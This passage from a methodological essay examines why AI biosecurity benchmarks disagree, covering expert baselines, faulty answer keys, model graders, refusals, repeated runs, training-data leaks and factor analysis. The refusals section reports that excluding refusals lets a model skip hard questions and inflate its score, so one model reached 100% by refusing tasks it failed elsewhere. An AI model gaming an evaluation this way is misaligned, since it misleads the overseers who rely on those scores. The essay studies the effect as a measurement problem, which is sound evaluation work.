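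These would be very large errors. The virologists answered questions in their own specialties, and it is hard to see how different pay or time limits would more than double their scores. ABC-Bench, which required programming, shows that an unsuitable set-up can leave most experts near zero, but VCT required no programming. Differences between the groups probably explain part of the discrepancy in OpenAI's results, and more of it on TroubleshootingBench than on VCT.

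SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares that model with human specialists on four sets of difficult questions, including VCT. The model scored higher than every individual expert on all four, so a weak or unlucky virologist can't explain the result. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had also outscored every expert on SecureBio's question sets in April. On ProtocolQA, however, GPT-5.6 Sol matches the median scientist.

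### Whether expert baselines are worth the trouble

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the chart also showed that the model was ahead of experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. McCaslin and colleagues add that a company that compares each model only with the previous one can miss how capable the whole series has become. Human skill changes slowly, so it is a steadier reference point.

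Human scores also indicate how hard a test is. Specialists score 22.1% on VCT, so the test is difficult regardless of how models do on it. That makes a low model score less reassuring.

People don't agree on who counts as an expert, and even if they did, a group of 12 or 19 would give only a rough estimate of expert performance. A scientist working alone is also an odd standard for troubleshooting. SecureBio describes how laboratory scientists who get stuck show pictures of their cells or gels to several colleagues with experience of the technique. A model might outperform each colleague individually and still give worse advice than they would give together.

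Human baselines also stop being informative once models outscore everyone tested. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a company may then leave out human scores if it explains why and offers another way to interpret the result. A stronger human baseline would often be better. Two or three specialists working together on each question, with internet access, might still outscore the models on VCT.

The case for keeping expert baselines is stronger, but company reports often use them too broadly. They help readers interpret one model's score on one test. They are poor pass marks, because a small change in the statistic or the group of experts can change whether a model passes. They are also unnecessary for comparing models with each other, as in Ivanov's puzzle.

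### Giving both tests to the same people

When the question is whether a model's standing against experts really differs between two tests, the best check is to have one group of people take both. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Define the group in advance, for example scientists who have run PCRs or similar procedures themselves in the past two years, and decide how many are needed.
2. Choose questions from both tests that fall within each person's specialties. Ask half the group to start with one test and half with the other, so that tiredness and practice affect both equally.
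3. Set the same rules for both tests. Try out the time limit on a few people first, allow the internet and familiar software but not AI, pay a bonus for good answers, and count blanks as wrong.
4. Grade the result, not the method. If the task is to design DNA fragments, accept them whether the person used a script, a web tool or a pencil.
5. Give the model exactly the questions that each person answered, and count how many people it beats on each test.
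6. Publish every person's pair of scores, with names removed, alongside the median and its uncertainty.

The main benefit of using the same experts on both tests is that the comparison no longer depends on whether the group is strong or weak. In the example with five experts, each person's score falls by between 0.81 and 1.05 in log-odds from Test A to Test B. The model's score falls by 0.85, which is within the human range and so needs no separate explanation.

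Using the same experts for both tests also reduces noise. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds on each test. With 12 people on one test and 12 different people on the other, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.33. If the same 12 people take both tests and their two scores correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.18. Two separate groups would need 40 people each to reach the same standard error.

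Such a study is affordable. If 24 scientists each answered 25 questions from each test, at ten minutes a question, they would together work 200 hours, only a little more than the ABC-Bench experts did. At $100 an hour, their fees would come to $20,000. Each person's score would be noisy with only 25 questions per test, so the researcher should rely on the group's average drop, not on whoever happened to score highest.

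If a model beat 22 of the 24 experts on VCT but only ten of them on ProtocolQA, a difference between expert groups could not explain the gap. The cause would have to be the questions, the grading or the model's abilities. If the model beat about the same number on both, the disagreement in OpenAI's reports would be mostly due to differences between the two expert groups.

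## Checking answer keys, graders, refusals and repeat runs

Two benchmarks can also give conflicting results for reasons unrelated to biology. An answer key may be wrong, a grader may mark correct answers wrong, or a safety filter may block a question before the model sees it. These faults are easier to check than theories about laboratory skill, and most of the checks need only the item-by-item answers.

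### Wrong answer keys

In his 2024 post on o1-preview, Righetti noted that hard multiple-choice tests often contain disputed questions. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU were free of errors. A near-final o1-preview had scored 69% on a troubleshooting test that had no expert score for comparison. Righetti argued that if this test had similar faults, 69% might already match the experts.

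Wrong keys limit the score a model can reach. If a share w of the keys on an open-answer test are wrong, a model that correctly solves a share k of the items will score k(1 − w), and a perfect model will score 1 − w. If every disputed GPQA key were wrong, the limit would be 74%. If half were wrong, it would be 87%.

This affects strong models far more than weak ones. With 20% of the keys wrong, two models that really solve 95% and 85% of the items will score 76% and 68%, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.21 in log-odds to 0.40. For two models that solve 20% and 10%, the gap only shrinks from 0.81 to 0.78. Wrong keys are therefore a poor explanation for Ivanov's puzzle, which involved low scores. Even if a fifth of ProtocolQA's keys were wrong, the discrepancy between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would only fall from 0.72 to 0.65. (On a multiple-choice test the chance correction becomes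 k = (p − g)/(1 − g − w), because a lucky guess can match a wrong key.)

Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) shows how much faulty questions can matter. Phylo, which makes an AI agent called Biomni Lab, examined the questions that agents had failed in BixBench, the test of biological data analysis. Some were ambiguous. For example, one did not say whether "benign" samples included "likely benign" ones. Others had a wrong reference answer because its author had used a different file from the one named in the question. Phylo sampled questions from the benchmark, removed or rewrote the faulty ones with domain experts' help, and tested the same agents on the resulting 50.

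| Agent | Full BixBench | 50 checked questions | First score as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 59% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 54% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 60% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 63% |

The last column is nearly the same in every row, as it would be if about 40% of the questions had no answer that any agent could reach. But the 50 questions may also be easier than the rest, and Phylo had more reason to notice faults that hurt its own agent than faults that didn't. In *Speak to a Protein*, Navarro, Torrens-Fontanals and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the subset comes from a blog post without peer review. They still chose it over the original to test their own system, because faulty questions would affect the score as much as ability does.

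The direct way to check a key is to have specialists solve the problems without seeing it. *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, from the biology software company LatchBio, describes such a check on the company's data-analysis benchmark. Only 94 of 159 problems passed the first round. Some of the other 65 may have had correct keys, because some experts had made mistakes or, short of time, had put in little effort. When no expert finds the expected answer, the scores alone can't show whether the question is very hard or the key is wrong. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic removed four badly worded questions from its benchmark and kept 23 that none of up to five experts had solved.

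A check that takes less work starts with the items on which strong models from different companies give the same answer, but one that differs from the key. Two specialists can review those items and an equal number chosen at random. Without the random items, the reviewers would find only errors that had lowered the models' scores and miss any that had raised them.

### Automatic graders

Open-ended answers need a grader, which is usually another model. The grader receives the question, the answer and either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of points a good answer should contain. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the grader compares each step of a written protocol with the closest step in a reference protocol and gives a point if the content and level of detail match. It does this five times, and the median score counts.

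Suppose the reference answer to the PCR question is "lower the annealing temperature to 58 °C". One model writes exactly that. Another suggests trying several temperatures between 54 °C and 64 °C and keeping the best, which many biologists would do. A strict grader rejects the second answer and a lenient one accepts it, so the choice of grader can determine which model scores higher.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used an automatic grader to score 11 models' instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary tests, the grader performed as well as human experts using the same rubrics, though the researchers want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. A later study from their research institute, RAND, found that the average error of a grader using a single rubric was 9 to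 25 percentage points lower than that of simpler automatic graders. The single-rubric grader did about as well as a small group of people without expert training, which is a low standard for protocol repairs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, advise against complicated prompting methods unless evidence from the same field shows that they help.

An automatic grader's rate of agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about written cases, one version of the grader agreed with a human on 86.5% of questions, almost as often as two humans agreed with each other (88.6%). Agreement also depends on the grading scale. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, measured agreement between graders and people from 0 to 1. It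 was 0.72 to 0.76 when an answer could only pass or fail a criterion, and about 0.20 lower when partial credit was possible.

A grader can be biased toward one model even when its overall agreement is high. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, and the grader misses 5% of the first model's correct answers and 20% of the second's but makes no other errors. The models will score 47.5% and 40%, although the grader marks about 94% of all answers correctly. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for each model.

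Bias is a particular concern when a model grades itself. For a set of long written questions in 2024, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview as the grader while also testing it, and checked the grades against one expert's. *BenchBench-Protocol* uses GPT-5.6 Terra, one of its nine tested models. As a check, Benchling had Claude Opus 5, another tested model, regrade 20 of the 149 tasks:

| Model tested | Score from GPT-5.6 Terra | Score from Claude Opus 5 | Increase in points |
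|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0% | 65.6% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6% | 54.9% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5% | 51.3% | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.2% | 49.8% | 6.6 |
| All nine models | 41.4% | 47.1% | 5.7 |

Benchling reports no significant difference between the graders, but its figures contradict this. Opus 5 gave every model a higher score than Terra did, and none of the nine 95% confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. The difference was largest for Opus 5's own answers. Opus 5 might score its own style of answer too high, or Terra might score that style too low, and two graders are not enough to tell which. A third grader from another company, or human specialists, could settle it. The top five models rank in the same order under both graders, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. A score of 59% on this benchmark can't be meaningfully compared with 59%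 on another benchmark that uses a different grader.

### Refusals

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question. As with the questions that experts skip, the choice between counting refusals as wrong and leaving them out can reverse a ranking. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran 111 data-analysis tasks three times on each of 22 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The last column below adds the share of refused attempts to the share answered correctly, which gives the highest score the model could have had if it had not refused.

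| Model and harness | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 50.3% | 42.3% | about 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, PI | 44.6% | about 31% | about 62% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | about 44% | 44.1% | about 45% |

Opus 5 ranks first of the 22 when refusals are left out. Counting them as wrong puts Grok 4.6 first and moves Opus 4.8 from third to eleventh. Wang and colleagues prefer to leave refusals out, because counting them as wrong penalises a model for its safeguards rather than for a lack of ability. But leaving them out lets a model skip hard questions without lowering its score. In one category, Opus 4.8 scored 100% in the PI harness and 58% in Claude Code, because in PI it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. When refusals counted as wrong, the scores were 38% and 36%.

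The problem is worse when a model refuses most of a test. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored a pre-release GPT-5.5 on one of its question sets when refusals were excluded. But Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions, so it answered fewer than one in ten of all the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost none.

On ABLE, SecureBio's set of nine protein-design tasks for AI agents, GPT-5.5 was the one model that refused. It performed as well as other leading models only after SecureBio excluded every run containing a refusal, which left so few runs that it is hard to conclude much. The exclusion also removed some successful runs, because the model sometimes declined, offered a safer alternative, and then gave an answer that earned points on the original task. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the raw score was above zero.

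Most refusals come from the provider's filters rather than the model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 16 configurations refused between 7% and 74% of 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined 4%. LatchBio suspects that the filters react to words such as "pathogen". If so, a virology test will trigger more refusals than a PCR test of equal difficulty, and two benchmarks of the same skill could disagree for that reason alone. Results can also shift when a provider changes its filters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added a filter.

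The safest approach is to report the shares of correct, wrong and refused answers separately, then check whether a conclusion holds both when all refusals count as wrong and when all count as correct. GPT-6 Astra's shortfall on ProtocolQA holds in both cases. Even with every refusal counted as correct, it scores 45.37%, well below the strong expert's 54%. With refusals excluded, it would score about 43% on ProtocolQA, 57% on TroubleshootingBench and 60% on VCT, so refusals have, if anything, made the disagreement look smaller.

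If the conclusion depends on the scoring rule, a researcher can compare two models on only the items both answered, or ask the developer to switch the filter off. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training, which set a record on a task that the launch version refused outright.

### Settings and repeated runs

The same model can get quite different scores depending on the harness used to run it. In Wang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.3% in one harness, 45.4% in a second and 43.0% in a third. GPT-5.5 scored 37% in one harness and 29% in another. The harness matters less when a test consists only of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored about 68% on World Class Bio both with and without OpenAI's Codex harness.

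Most models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Benchling ran every model at its highest setting, but companies define these settings differently. Claude Opus 5 may use far more computation at its highest setting than Grok 4.5 does at its own. A score at default effort is not comparable with a score at either model's highest setting.

Benchmark makers also have to decide what to do with unusable answers and repeated attempts. BenchBench-Protocol gives each model ten attempts per task, averages the scores, and gives zero for refusals and for responses in the wrong format. The fourth column below leaves the unusable answers out, assuming that they would have been of average quality:

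| Model | Average score | Unusable answers | Average without them | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 4.2% | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 0% | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 12.1% | 42.0% | 54.9% |

Sol has a higher average score than Kimi K3, and Luna has a higher average score than GLM 5.2. When unusable answers are left out, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are ahead instead, by less than a point. They are clearly ahead when only the best of ten attempts is counted. Kimi K3's answers vary more than Sol's, so its best one is better. A scientist would benefit from that only if they could tell which of the ten answers was best.

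Repeated attempts may also explain why GPT-4o has two scores on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's 57% (62 of 108 questions) came from taking the most common of 32 answers to each question. If Ivanov's 53% came from single attempts, voting alone could account for the difference of about five questions. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the majority of 32 attempts will be right about 87% of the time.

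The two scores could also come from different versions of GPT-4o, because OpenAI sometimes updates a model without changing its name. In December 2024, OpenAI warned that some of its results differed from those in September because it had tested a newer GPT-4o and the final o1-preview. On ProtocolQA, a near-final o1-preview scored 73.1% and the final version scored 81%, a larger gap than that between GPT-4o and Claude in Ivanov's example. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* report also uses scores from the latest versions of older models, so these scores may differ from those published at launch.

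Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal how someone ran a test. In OpenAI's September 2024 report, four of five scores on a LAB-Bench DNA cloning task were exactly 39.4%. Righetti thought this was unlikely to happen by chance and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement. He said the task had 41 questions, but a single run on 41 questions can't score 39.4%, because 16 correct answers give 39.0% and 17 give 41.5%. Averaging several runs or using a subset of the questions could produce that score. The report says OpenAI used 33 questions, and 13 correct out of 33 is 39.4%. The fifth score, 36.4%, is 12 out of 33.

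That explains the number but not why four scores were the same. If five unrelated models each get about 40% right, the chance that at least four have the same score is below 1%. But these models were closely related, and voting removes most of the random variation, so they may have solved the same 13 questions. Comparing their individual answers would show whether they did.

The same arithmetic works on newer results. No whole number of correct answers out of 108 gives GPT-6 Astra's 41.36% on ProtocolQA, but 134 out of 324 (three times 108) does, which suggests that OpenAI averaged three runs.

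### Leaked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data. A model may then remember that the answer to a PCR question is "lower the annealing temperature" without reading the protocol. Models trained after a benchmark's release would have an advantage over older ones on that benchmark, but not on one whose questions stayed private.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues published only part of their questions and ran the models without internet access, so the models couldn't look up the source papers. The unpublished protocols that Laurent and colleagues included in ProtocolQA2 serve the same purpose. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models on virology questions that SecureBio had kept private. When the models could browse, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged run.

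A benchmark maker can also use private questions to measure a leak, by writing one pool of questions, publishing a random half and keeping the other half private. Suppose an older model scores 45% on the public half and 44% on the private half, while a newer one scores 70% and 60%. The gap between the halves is 0.40 larger in log-odds for the newer model, which suggests that it has seen some of the public questions. With 100 questions in each half, that difference would be only about one standard error. The benchmark would need about 830 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

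When a benchmark has no private half, a researcher can plant a new error in an old protocol. In the PCR example, they could restore the annealing temperature to 58 °C and shorten the 72 °C step so much that the enzyme can't finish a copy. A model that still recommends a lower annealing temperature is probably repeating a remembered answer. A model that finds the new error may have seen the original protocol, but it has at least compared the original with the version it was given.

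Leaks probably don't explain the 2026 disagreement, because they would have raised Astra's score on the public test, ProtocolQA, and Astra did worst on that test.

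## Testing whether benchmarks share a skill across many models

If two tests still disagree after someone has corrected their answer keys, matched their formats and given them to the same experts, the remaining explanation is that they measure different skills. Comparing two models can't settle this, because any two models differ in many ways. Researchers need scores from dozens of models on several tests, and a way to tell whether tests agree because they measure the same skill or because they use the same format.

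### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method for checking whether tests measure the same skill. In their multitrait-multimethod matrix, a researcher measures at least two skills ("traits"), each in at least two ways, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. Two tests of the same skill should correlate even if their formats differ, and they should correlate more strongly than two tests of different skills that share a format.

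Suppose that 60 models take four tests. Two measure troubleshooting and two measure sequence analysis (finding and manipulating parts of DNA sequences), and each skill has one multiple-choice and one open-ended test. These correlations are invented:

| | Troubleshooting, multiple choice | Sequences, multiple choice | Troubleshooting, open | Sequences, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, multiple choice | (0.88) | | | |
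| Sequences, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.93) | | |
| Troubleshooting, open | 0.70 | 0.60 | (0.85) | |
| Sequences, open | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 | (0.92) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores would agree with scores from a second, similar set of questions. The other figures are correlations between pairs of tests. The first row contains only a reliability. In the second row, 0.80 is for two multiple-choice tests of different skills. In the third row, 0.70 is for the two troubleshooting tests, and 0.60 is for two tests that share neither a skill nor a format. In the last row, 0.62 is for the other pair that shares neither, 0.84 is for the two sequence tests, and 0.72 is for the two open-ended tests.

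*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to workplace assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, as they are here. Each same-skill correlation should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither skill nor format, and both are. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different skills tested in the same format, which are 0.80 and 0.72. The sequence tests meet this rule with a correlation of 0.84, but the troubleshooting tests fail it because theirs is only 0.70.

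Noise explains only part of the failure. The troubleshooting tests are the least reliable of the four, so noise lowers their correlation the most. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise. This raises the correlation to 0.81 for the two troubleshooting tests, 0.81 for the two open-ended tests, and 0.88 for the two multiple-choice tests. In this example, multiple-choice troubleshooting still has more in common with the other multiple-choice test than with open-ended troubleshooting.

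### Why correlated biology tests prove little

Now suppose the same models take a mathematics test, and each of the four biology tests correlates with it at 0.75. Multiple-choice troubleshooting then correlates more strongly with mathematics than with open-ended troubleshooting, even though the mathematics test doesn't measure laboratory skill. Better models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests will correlate.

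Testing models of widely different ability inflates the correlation between benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, an old generation of models averages 30% on both a biology and a mathematics test, and a new generation averages 70% on both. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between the tests is only 0.2. Combining the generations in equal numbers raises the correlation to 0.95, almost entirely because the new models score higher on both tests.

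Epoch AI found a similar pattern in real scores after sorting benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores for models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with each other, while a benchmark that covers only recent models can correlate less with others.

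A correlation of 0.8 between ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench would be weak evidence that they measure the same skill, unless it were clearly higher than each test's correlation with mathematics or coding benchmarks across the same models.

### Evidence for a general factor

Researchers can summarise the correlations between many tests with principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the first sum captures most of the variation and gives every test a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor. Factor analysis is a related method that also allows for noise in each test.

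In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in major models' published scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) report similar analyses. Kearns used a public leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score.

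| Source | Data | Variation captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 19 subtasks of one reasoning benchmark | 72% of the variation the subtasks share |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A collection of benchmark answers called WILD | Almost 70% |
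| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores. The percentages in the table depend heavily on which models and tests each researcher included, so they can't be ranked. But a large general factor appears in every data set.

There is less agreement about whether anything else matters. WILD has up to three factors that stand out from random data, while the analysis of 156 models found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* describes the same disagreement between two 2023 studies, one of which found three factors and the other a single factor. It suggests that a set of tests can reveal how abilities are organised only if it covers most of the relevant ones. None of the analyses in the table was designed to separate laboratory skills, so they can't show whether troubleshooting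 is a separate skill.

Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Newer models might be more specialised, but Krakauer treats the result as provisional for lack of data. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even in random data.

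Epoch AI offers two explanations for a general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves a model's performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The difference matters for biology because in a contingent world, a developer could remove the correlation between biology and mathematics scores by leaving biology documents out of the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with sensitive biology documents.

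A large general factor also makes single-number summaries attractive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, and Epoch AI's index uses this method. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines biology tests into one score. Such an index is useful for tracking progress, but like any average, it can't help with Ivanov's puzzle. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on Epoch's index despite being very capable in its own field.

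### Removing the general level

To find out whether two tests share a specific skill, a researcher can compare models of equal general ability. The partial correlation estimates what remains of a correlation after this adjustment. If two tests have a correlation r with each other and correlations a and b with a measure of general ability, the partial correlation is

(r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the invented example, the mathematics test can serve as the general measure, so a and b are both 0.75. For the two troubleshooting tests, the result is (0.70 − 0.5625)/0.4375, or about 0.31.

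| Pair of tests | In common | Correlation | After removing the general level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, both formats | Skill | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Troubleshooting, both formats | Skill | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Both multiple-choice tests | Format | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Both open-ended tests | Format | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Multiple-choice troubleshooting, open sequences | Neither | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Multiple-choice sequences, open troubleshooting | Neither | 0.60 | 0.09 |

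The pairs with nothing in common had correlations of about 0.6, but little of that remains once the models' general level is removed. The sequence tests still share a lot. The troubleshooting tests share something, but less than either pair with a common format. The order of the pairs stays the same here only because all four tests are equally related to mathematics. If open-ended troubleshooting had a correlation of 0.85 with mathematics, the remaining correlation between the troubleshooting tests would fall from 0.31 to 0.18.

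The general measure should come from tests outside the comparison. If a researcher uses the average of the four biology tests instead, what remains of each model's four scores after removing that average must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. This alone pushes the remaining correlations towards an average of −0.33, which would make the tests seem to measure opposing skills. With 40 tests, the effect would be only about −0.03.

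A model's size is another possible measure of its general level. Kearns found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the 19 reasoning subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and that the dominant factor seemed to be partly a stand-in for size. But developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so researchers who want to include those models need another measure.

Removing the general level can also remove some of the skill being tested. If troubleshooting is largely careful general reasoning, a good test of it should correlate highly with mathematics scores. A partial correlation near zero would then mean that the two tests share no separate laboratory skill, but both could still predict which models are good at troubleshooting.

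After the general factor, Epoch AI found a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them are Claude models, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Ivanov's example is among the five highest models on this component, and two versions of GPT-4o are among the five lowest. Ivanov's two models therefore seem unusually dissimilar, which makes a real difference between them on two protocol tests more plausible. The component does not explain why Claude did worse on BioLP-bench, since it has nothing to do with protocols.

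In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single general ability is enough to explain how models answer questions across benchmarks. They used answers from over 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard, and compared how well different sets of assumed abilities predicted answers they had held back. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC was 0.90 with a single general ability and rose to 0.95 when they added a separate ability for each benchmark. Each benchmark therefore measured something beyond general ability, but this could as easily reflect the way its questions were written as a separate skill.

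### Comparing skill and format in 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's method to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Existing benchmarks don't cover every skill in every format, so the researchers gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge". They then compared the correlations between benchmarks that share a label with the correlations between benchmarks that don't.

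For abilities, the labels made little difference to how highly benchmarks correlated. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as highly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, and only summarisation differed from the rest. The method can detect large differences, however. Models that scored higher on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on tests of answering harmless ones, because they refused more of both.

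Desai and colleagues then predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When the researchers divided formats only into model-graded and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient disappeared. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the model-graded refusal tests.

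None of these labels is a laboratory skill, and the researchers did not remove the general level, though they recommend doing so. But ProtocolQA is multiple-choice and BioLP-bench uses a model as grader, so they differ in the feature that mattered most here. Their disagreement would be unsurprising even if both tested troubleshooting well.

Desai and colleagues also examined individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model twice, once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted the 20% of answers they had held back. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ slightly more from each other than from knowledge benchmarks.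 For tests of refusing harmful and harmless requests, the gain was 0.062.

Anyone with item-by-item answers from a few dozen models could run this analysis on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. For comparison, they could split BioLP-bench into two random halves and estimate a separate ability for each, which should improve predictions by about zero. If separate abilities for the two benchmarks improve predictions by much more than that, one shared skill is not enough to explain the scores. The difference could still come from the format, so the researcher would need versions of both benchmarks in both formats.

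Another of their tests checks whether a benchmark is mislabeled by comparing its average correlation with benchmarks under its own label to its average correlation with benchmarks under another. When the researchers scored BBQ, a well-known social bias benchmark, by accuracy, its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A researcher could check ProtocolQA the same way, by comparing its correlations with other troubleshooting benchmarks to its correlations with reading comprehension benchmarks.

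### A small matrix from Meta

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives four models' scores on several biology tests in different formats. The first four tests use VCT's all-or-nothing scoring.

| Test | Format | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Several correct options | 47.4% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 32.7% |
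| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Several correct options | 48.1% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 31.2% |
| VCT, text-only | Several correct options | 40.7% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 23.8% |
| Meta's laboratory knowledge test | Several correct options | 42.2% | 40.7% | 35.2% | 28.7% |
| Meta's protocol test | One correct option | 50.3% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| BioLP-bench | Open-ended | 25.0% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 17.7% |

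The four models rank in the same order on all four tests whose questions have several correct options. Meta groups its protocol test and BioLP-bench together under experimental design, but the models' rankings on those two tests have a correlation of −0.4. This is the pattern to expect if question format affects rankings more than skill does, but four models are too few to establish that. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24. SecureBio also made three of the four tests that agree, so the agreement may come from a shared style of question-writing.

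The reversal between Qwen3-Coder and Code World Model is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-Coder scores 7.4 points higher on Meta's protocol test but 5.2 points lower on BioLP-bench. In log-odds, without correcting for guessing, the two gaps differ by 0.71, or 3.6 standard errors. That would fall to 1.8 standard errors if clustering by protocol doubled the errors on both tests. Meta's questions cover the order of steps, corrections and missing steps, while BioLP-bench requires finding a planted mistake, so the models may differ in how well they do those tasks as well as in how they handle the formats.

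### Overall level and profile

Two findings about biology tests seem to conflict. *BenchBench-Protocol* concludes that its nine models "differ in overall level rather than in profile", meaning that none is especially suited to one area of laboratory work. Laurent and colleagues, however, found very uneven results on LABBench2's questions about DNA sequences. Models did worst when finding or changing a specific part of a longer sequence, for example to design primers, and better when judging a sequence as a whole. The researchers warn that a total score can hide such weak points.

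Both can be true, because the weakest tasks were the same for every model. Suppose one model scores 70% on calculations and 50% on primer design, while another scores 50% and 30%. Both models are worse at primer design, but the first leads by 0.85 in log-odds on each task, so they have the same profile. A correlation across models isn't affected by how hard each task is. It would show separate skills only if some models were relatively good at primers and others at calculations.

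*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service and found another shared weakness. Every model scored lower on scientific accuracy than on communication, with averages of 6.22 and 7.33 out of 10. Developers would want to know this, but because every model shares the weakness, it gives no reason to expect two tests to rank the models differently.

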